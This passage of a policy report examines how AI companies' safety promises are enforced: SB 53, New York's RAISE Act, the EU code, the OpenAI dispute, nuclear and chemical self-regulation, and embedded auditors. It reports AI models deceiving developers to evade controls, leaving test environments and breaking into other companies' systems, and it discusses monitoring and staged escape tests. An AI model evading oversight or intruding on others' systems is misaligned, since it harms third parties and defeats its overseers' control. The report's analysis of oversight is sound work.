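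Vagueness is a problem here as well, because judges often dismiss general optimism as something no sensible investor would rely on. Securities law also compensates the wrong people from a safety point of view, because the company pays its investors, while the people whose systems its model damaged have to bring their own cases. If a broken promise does not lower the share price, investors will have little to claim.

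### Liability may make companies promise less

Stricter enforcement can discourage companies from making specific safety promises. Suppose a promise brings a developer $5 million in extra sales but carries a 10% chance of a legal claim that would cost $30 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so the promise is worth making. If stricter enforcement raises the cost of a claim to $60 million, the expected cost rises to $6 million, and the company's lawyers will advise it to say something vaguer or nothing at all.

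ICLE raised this concern about the FTC's July proposal, warning that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI providers to tell consumers less. Developers already protect themselves with warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". A company could write a similar warning about its safety controls. If the warning was clear and prominent enough, customers would have little basis for claiming that the company had misled them. The warning would tell customers about the controls' limits, but it would not improve the controls.

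Liability also falls only on companies that made the promise. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, for example, so nobody can accuse it of breaking the Accord's promises. If the FTC's first case were against a signatory that had published an honest but overambitious plan, companies that had not signed would feel they had made the right choice.

This argument supports careful enforcement more strongly than it supports no enforcement. Customers learn nothing from a promise that a company can break without penalty, so losing some of those promises would do little harm. The FTC could also begin with clear falsehoods, such as falsely claiming that an audit took place, and leave alone companies that tried to meet a difficult target and openly reported missing it.

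Companies kept joining Privacy Shield, even though membership exposed them to FTC enforcement, because it gave them a lawful way to receive European data. The Accord offers its signatories only good publicity and perhaps a lower chance of regulation. A government that wanted specific promises could offer something more valuable to companies that make them, such as preference when it buys AI services. Some states have instead required large developers to publish safety plans and banned false statements about AI risk, so developers there cannot avoid liability by saying nothing.

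## Laws that bind a company to its own safety plan

Deception law punishes a company for describing its safety measures falsely, but it doesn't require the company to have any. California requires large AI developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them, follow them and tell the truth about them. New York will do the same from January 2027.

A law that binds a company to its own safety plan is a hybrid of a voluntary commitment and a regulation, because the company still chooses most of what it promises. The federal braking standard, by contrast, sets the safety level itself. Once it applies, it will require every new car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. If the law instead held carmakers to their own plans, one could promise that its cars will stop from 60 mph and another only from 20 mph. The regulator could punish either company for missing its own figure,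 but the second could legally sell a far more dangerous car.

The hybrid form is most useful when people can't agree on the right level of safety. In 2020, NHTSA refused to evaluate driverless-car companies' self-assessments because developers had no agreed way to judge them. A court applying a hybrid law doesn't need an agreed method, because it only has to decide whether the company followed its own plan.

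Neither state requires a public authority to approve the plan, as Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation" would, so a weak plan has the same legal status as a strong one.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House Accord, and the law took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) states in its opening findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature made the practice compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

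**Who is covered.** A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods let a developer match the capability of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with a fifth of the computation, the new model would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

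A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company.

The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. A developer might write that it decides case by case whether to bring in outside assessors, and it would be hard to prove that this broke the law. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed by a model acting without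 meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

**Reports.** By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

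No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the state does not have to show that the statement mattered to a consumer.

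Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or does not follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements.

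A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If following its framework would delay a model by a month and cost $50 million, a single fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the attorney general might argue that each day of a continuing violation counts separately, which would bring the fines for 60 days to as much as $60 million. The company would presumably reply that a release counts as only one violation.

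SB 53 gives the attorney general no specific power to halt a release or order a repair. But a court judgment would provide a credible finding that a company had broken its own plan, and none of the voluntary AI accords has a procedure for making such a finding.

California requires companies to have safety plans and to follow them, but no agency has to evaluate whether the plans are any good. The National Transportation Safety Board wanted that kind of official evaluation for driverless cars.

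### Incidents that a developer need not report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines are reasonably tight, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty under that part of the definition to report it until the theft caused death or injury.

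A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Anthropic disclosed the recent cases in which Claude models left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems, though these rules might not have required it to, depending on whether the models deceived Anthropic and how dangerous the behaviour was.

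The public won't see the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's open-records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names. Withholding this information protects sensitive details and may encourage candour, but it also means the summary won't harm any developer's reputation.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The act does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

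The amended act largely follows California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and almost the same definition of an incident. However, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer only 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation.

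New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could therefore cost a company $28 million, compared with $10 million in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, so ten violations could have cost up to $280 million.

New York's Department of Financial Services will also have a dedicated office, paid for by large developers. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying its share of the costs. The office does not have to approve the model, as it would under a licence, and the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a very small amount for a large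 developer.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. New York could therefore fill some gaps without waiting for the legislature, whereas California would need a new statute to change most of SB 53.

### The European Union's code of practice

In the European Union, a company can decline to sign a code of practice but must still obey the law behind it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

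The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show that they meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory agrees to write a safety framework, much as California requires. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories and may have to answer more questions about how it meets them.

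Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission, whose AI Office supervises these developers, could impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, roughly 3,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

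A company that follows a weak framework is safe from the penalty for non-compliance in California, but it could still be in breach in Europe, because the AI Act requires it to reduce the risk regardless of what its framework says.

### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the plan that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as safeguards against a model acting deceptively,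 sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

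The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The allegation remains unproven, but it shows that publication helps outsiders detect possible breaches, because the Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report without access to OpenAI's internal information.

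The dispute also exposes a weakness in letting companies write their own binding rules, since they can benefit from unclear ones. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, and a judge could treat a safety framework the same way. SB 53 doesn't require this, but it does direct courts to interpret it liberally in support of its purposes.

OpenAI's good faith might not settle the matter either. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI if the company sincerely but wrongly said it had complied. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a court would have to decide what the framework required and whether OpenAI did it.

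### Weakening the plan the day before

A company that can change its safety framework whenever it likes may never need to break it. Suppose a developer's framework requires two outside teams to approve any model with dangerous hacking abilities before its release. On 9 March one team approves a new model and the other refuses. On 10 March the company lowers the requirement to one approval, and on 11 March it releases the model.

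SB 53 requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In this example the deadline is 9 April, 29 days after the release. The act does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework. It also does not require advance notice or let any official reject the justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor and that companies can change their plans "as needed" but may not violate or lie about them.

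The company would still take some legal risks:

- It has to publish a transparency report by 11 March, including a summary of the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the report implied that both teams had approved the model, or that the old framework still applied, it could be misleading.
- The justification has to be honest. If emails showed that the company changed the rule only to meet a launch date, a published claim that one team was just as safe could be a false statement about how it manages risk.
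- The framework must describe how the company updates it. If it promises that the board will review every change, and the board did not review this one, the company may have failed to comply with its own framework.
- The date matters. If the company released the model on 11 March and changed the framework on 12 March, it had already broken the old version.

The attorney general might also argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes a new one, so the two-team rule still applied on 11 March. The 30-day allowance makes that argument difficult, because it implies that a company can change its framework before publishing the change.

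A developer could state in its framework that no weaker rule takes effect until 60 days after it is published. SB 53 would make that promise enforceable for as long as it remained in the framework. But the company might amend the waiting period first, unless the clause also covered such amendments.

| Text | What a company must do when it changes its plan | Can it weaken the plan today and release a model tomorrow? |
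|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Apparently yes |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same, though the new office may add reporting rules | Apparently yes |
| EU code of practice | Record the reasons and give the AI Office the new version within five business days | Only if it still meets its duties under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Yes |

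A law could let a company tighten its safety plan immediately but make it wait before weakening the plan, unless an independent expert confirms that the old rule was mistaken. Without this exception, a test that gives false alarms could delay a safe model. Someone would have to decide which changes weaken the plan, and that will not always be obvious, because a company may replace one test with a different one.

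A stricter amendment rule would also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that knows it can't easily weaken a commitment later may write "we will consider outside review" instead of "two outside teams must approve". Requiring minimum contents for the framework would limit this, but the more a legislature requires, the closer it comes to setting the safety level itself.

### California's executive order

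Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026, eleven days before the Accord. It cites apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise the governor on whether at least four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

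- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organizations in their labs to carry out regular audits
- requiring independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- extending the incidents that developers must report to include a range of losses of control, such as those that developers had recently disclosed

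The last change would fix much of the problem with SB 53's narrow definition. The second change comes closest to dealing with weakened plans, since a verifier might refuse to approve a framework that had just lost an important safeguard. But the order's list includes neither a waiting period nor a ban on weakening a framework without good reason.

The order does not change the developers' duties, and the legislature would have to pass any amendments. Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027, seven weeks after the deadline for the recommendations, so his successor will probably decide how hard to push for them.

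California also has to set up a system of verifiers before it can send any into labs. Earlier in September, Newsom signed SB 813, which TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes as the first state framework for certifying organizations that assess AI models for safety. The executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for applicants.

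### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove all these state duties. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. President Trump has issued an executive order seeking to prevent states from regulating AI, and a group of senators wants to repeal the order, according to Senator Brian Schatz's office. But a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order alone, so a general override would need an act of Congress.

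Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Republicans' earlier attempts to pass a quick override had lost momentum by June 2026. By then, OpenAI was arguing for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build a national law on existing state measures. Companies have a fair argument for a single law, because a developer operating in both California and New York will soon have two deadlines for reporting the same incident, and other states may add more.

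The leading House proposal would override some state AI laws and add new federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June and later split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general consumer protection law. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

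The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the federal duties. Like SB 53, it would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks, publish information about their models and report incidents. Unlike SB 53, it would also require review by independent verification organizations. If Congress passed both these duties and the override, the federal system could be stronger than California's, depending on who enforced it and how large the penalties were. If it passed only the override, developers would lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks, and no federal duty would replace it.

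In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a House vote in December. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

Senators discussed a tougher deal, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 14 September 2026). Negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions even if its own plan left them out. A power to block models would come close to pre-market approval.

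By 29 September those talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The same day, as the AI companies' leaders met Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

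Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also sought unanimous consent that day for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. One senator can defeat such a request by objecting, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to keep trying. The objection shows how easily Congress can leave the matter to the states and the companies, though not how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote.

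### Putting the Accord into law

In the text reproduced by The Western Journal, the Accord's signatories wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They set no date for this and named no event that would trigger it. They also said they were committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so the lack of a law does not excuse them from carrying these out.

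Congress could require every frontier developer to have the Accord's four layers of controls and audits. But unless the law also set standards for the controls, each company would still decide how safe its models had to be.

A signatory covered by SB 53 can give its promises legal force in California, without waiting for Congress, by writing them into its safety framework. The framework must already describe how the company uses outside assessors and ensures that it follows its own procedures. If the company commits in its framework to having an outside auditor test its controls every year, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, at least for controls on catastrophic risks. The minimum standards that the signatories have promised by 31 January 2027 might also count as "industry-consensus best practices", which each framework must address.

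Companies may be reluctant to write a promised audit into their frameworks because breaking the promise, which otherwise carries no penalty, could then cost them $1 million per violation. A company that did so could later remove the audit, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

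## Industry bodies and outside auditors as enforcers

If a company's safety framework promises an outside audit, California law requires the company to have it done, but the company can choose an auditor who is unlikely to find much. An industry body that inspects its own members has a similar problem, because the members pay for it. Auditors and industry bodies can still be useful, since they often understand a technology better than any regulator. How strict they are seems to depend mostly on who chooses and pays them, and on what happens after a bad report.

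### How INPO puts pressure on nuclear plants

The owners of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Even an operator with a perfect safety record could suffer for another operator's mistake. The meltdown killed nobody, but utilities later canceled nearly 100 plants that they had planned or begun to build.

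In 2010 testimony reprinted by the consultancy StoneTurn, James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that INPO inspected each plant about once every two years, with teams that included staff from other operators. The teams looked for excellence and not just compliance, he said, so a plant could obey every rule and still do badly. INPO now also watches plants between inspections, using operating data that companies can compare across the industry, according to ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

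In INPO's first five years, some members ignored its findings, so it began writing blunter reports and giving each plant a numerical rating. It also briefs the chief executive on every inspection, in front of the managers responsible, and discusses the ratings with all the chief executives at an annual conference. Ellis thought peer pressure was perhaps INPO's most effective tool. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, whose company ran dozens of power plants, as saying that he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

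Insurance also gives operators a financial reason to do well in INPO's ratings. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers only INPO members and considers those ratings when it sets premiums. Ellis said that plants had to carry this insurance, so an operator could not realistically leave INPO and keep its reactors running.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, backs this system with its power to close them. INPO has no such power, although Ellis said that its pressure had led operators to shut plants or delay restarting them on several occasions in its first 15 years.

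The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) used to send its reports to every member, but it later restricted each report to the company concerned because managers were more candid that way. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict INPO is. StoneTurn found that emergency reactor shutdowns had fallen by more than 90% since Three Mile Island, but federal oversight also improved in those years, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

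### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO's methods failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric operated. Zack Pate, INPO's president at the time, described this history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO sent a team back in April 1986, Pate met the two top executives privately, and that autumn the rating rose by one grade. But workers later described control room operators sleeping, playing video games, and having rubber band fights on duty. According to one account, everyone in the control room was once asleep at the same time.

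In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric Company hired six General Electric engineers to help make its operators more professional. The engineers told managers about the problems they saw, and when nothing changed, they went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

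The NRC was not much quicker than INPO to see the full extent of the problem, since it too was criticising the plant's management in 1986. The insurer, NEIL, doesn't seem to have helped either. Philadelphia Electric had arranged in 1984 for NEIL to receive every INPO evaluation, so it should have known about the bottom rating about a year before the shutdown.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Senior managers blamed the operators, while INPO insisted that the trouble started at headquarters. In a letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and he asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to TMIA, a local campaign group.

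The NRC later proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 current or former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company changed its management (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, INPO occupied the middle levels and the NRC the top. INPO knew what was wrong and whom to embarrass, but this company did not change course until it lost permission to operate.

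### Responsible Care before outside checks

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Every member had to take part. But companies reported on their own progress, no outsider checked their reports, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

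Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement; if anything, members improved more slowly than other companies.

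The companies that joined may have had harder problems to solve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a firm would join from the characteristics of its other plants, assuming that these did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

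In a companion paper, however, the same economists estimated that Responsible Care made an accident at a member's plant roughly 70% less likely. The results may differ because accidents stop production and injure the company's own employees, whereas toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. A programme without outside checks may work better when companies have their own reasons to want the result.

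The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. Both pollution studies use data from before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. Certifiers check that a company has a working system for managing risks, which is not the same as checking that its pollution has fallen. The company also hires its own certifier.

### Why an auditor may go easy on a client

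Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw at a company whose contract is worth $10 million to the auditor. If a critical report brings a 50% risk of losing the contract, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $5 million. Hiding it costs nothing unless someone finds out. If the chance of that is 5%, a purely selfish auditor will report the flaw only if exposure would cost more than $100 million ($5 million ÷ 0.05). If someone rechecks enough of the work to raise the chance to 50%, the auditor will report it as long as exposure would cost more than $10 million.

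Many auditors are more honest than this, and a company that wants to impress investors may prefer one known to be strict. But a company that wants an easy audit needs to find only one firm willing to provide it.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much difference these incentives make. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years.

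At those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians went back to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% were. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, where their incentives were different but their skills and character were presumably the same.

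In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close plants, and the dirtiest had the most to fear, so honest audits might have achieved much less without this threat. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

### Who is inspecting the AI companies

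The Accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each named outside evaluators and linked them to the Accord, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

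Both companies use "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company for a time.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to that of employees |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Part of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Limited to that subject |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Limited, at an early stage |
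| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during one large training run | Records and saved models from that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models and records |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

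Of the outside auditors, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the strongest position through its arrangement with Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can black out narrowly defined details but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question what Anthropic removes. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

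OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to give them more access, and does not let them publish results about models it uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI turned down, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

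Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

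OpenAI's four pilots also don't match the Accord, under which the auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, but the company agreed to a narrower study. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 such incidents, which the state says show a loss of control. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring once, and the two have provisionally agreed to a broader test, which would be closer to the audit the Accord describes.

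Each company promised to hire an "external auditor", according to the White House wording quoted by Channel NewsAsia, but it is unclear whether any of these evaluators counts as one. Transluce, for example, accepts no payment from OpenAI and will finish its pilot in January.

The government also tests some models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But testing a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the failure in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use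 of a model.

### Payment and access

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture announced that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same day as the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet this condition.

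Non-profits that take no fee avoid part of this problem, but they still depend on the company for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If Transluce's first report is harsh, OpenAI could give it less access for the 2027 assessment.

Embedding also puts social pressure on evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, so keeping them out of the building is a poor solution. Moving them between companies might help.

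Gujarat's system would deal with some of these conflicts. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could pay evaluators from it, assign them to companies, and have a second team repeat some of the work. The Accord includes no such arrangement, and the National Law Review notes that the Accord gives the government no role in selecting or approving auditors.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer could often guess which one it would get. But random assignment would stop the developer from dropping an evaluator over an unfavourable report, and in the $10 million example that would remove the auditor's main reason to hide the flaw.

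### Standards and licences for auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot at OpenAI. Such a standard helps readers judge how free an evaluator was, but it doesn't define how safe a model has to be.

Customers also need to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of an AI system, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Such a scale would help customers tell a six-week pilot from a permanent team of inspectors.

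California plans to certify auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to use independent verification organizations. If a state can withdraw an auditor's licence, the auditor has a reason not to be too lenient. But this may not be enough if companies still choose their own auditors. In Gujarat, auditors needed the regulator's approval to work, but when plants chose their own auditors, most plants that broke the particulate limit were still reported as meeting it.

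### Auditing without an agreed test of safety

Krywko reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. NHTSA gave a similar reason in 2020 for declining to evaluate driverless-car companies' safety reports. But an auditor who cannot measure how safe a model is can still check whether the company uses the controls it says it has.

For example, a developer might say that it monitors every session in which its AI agents can reach the internet. An auditor could pick 300 sessions at random from the server records and check that each one has a monitoring log. If 1% of all sessions had no log, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of missing the problem (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor could also stage harmless escape attempts without warning and record how many the monitors caught and how quickly the staff reacted.

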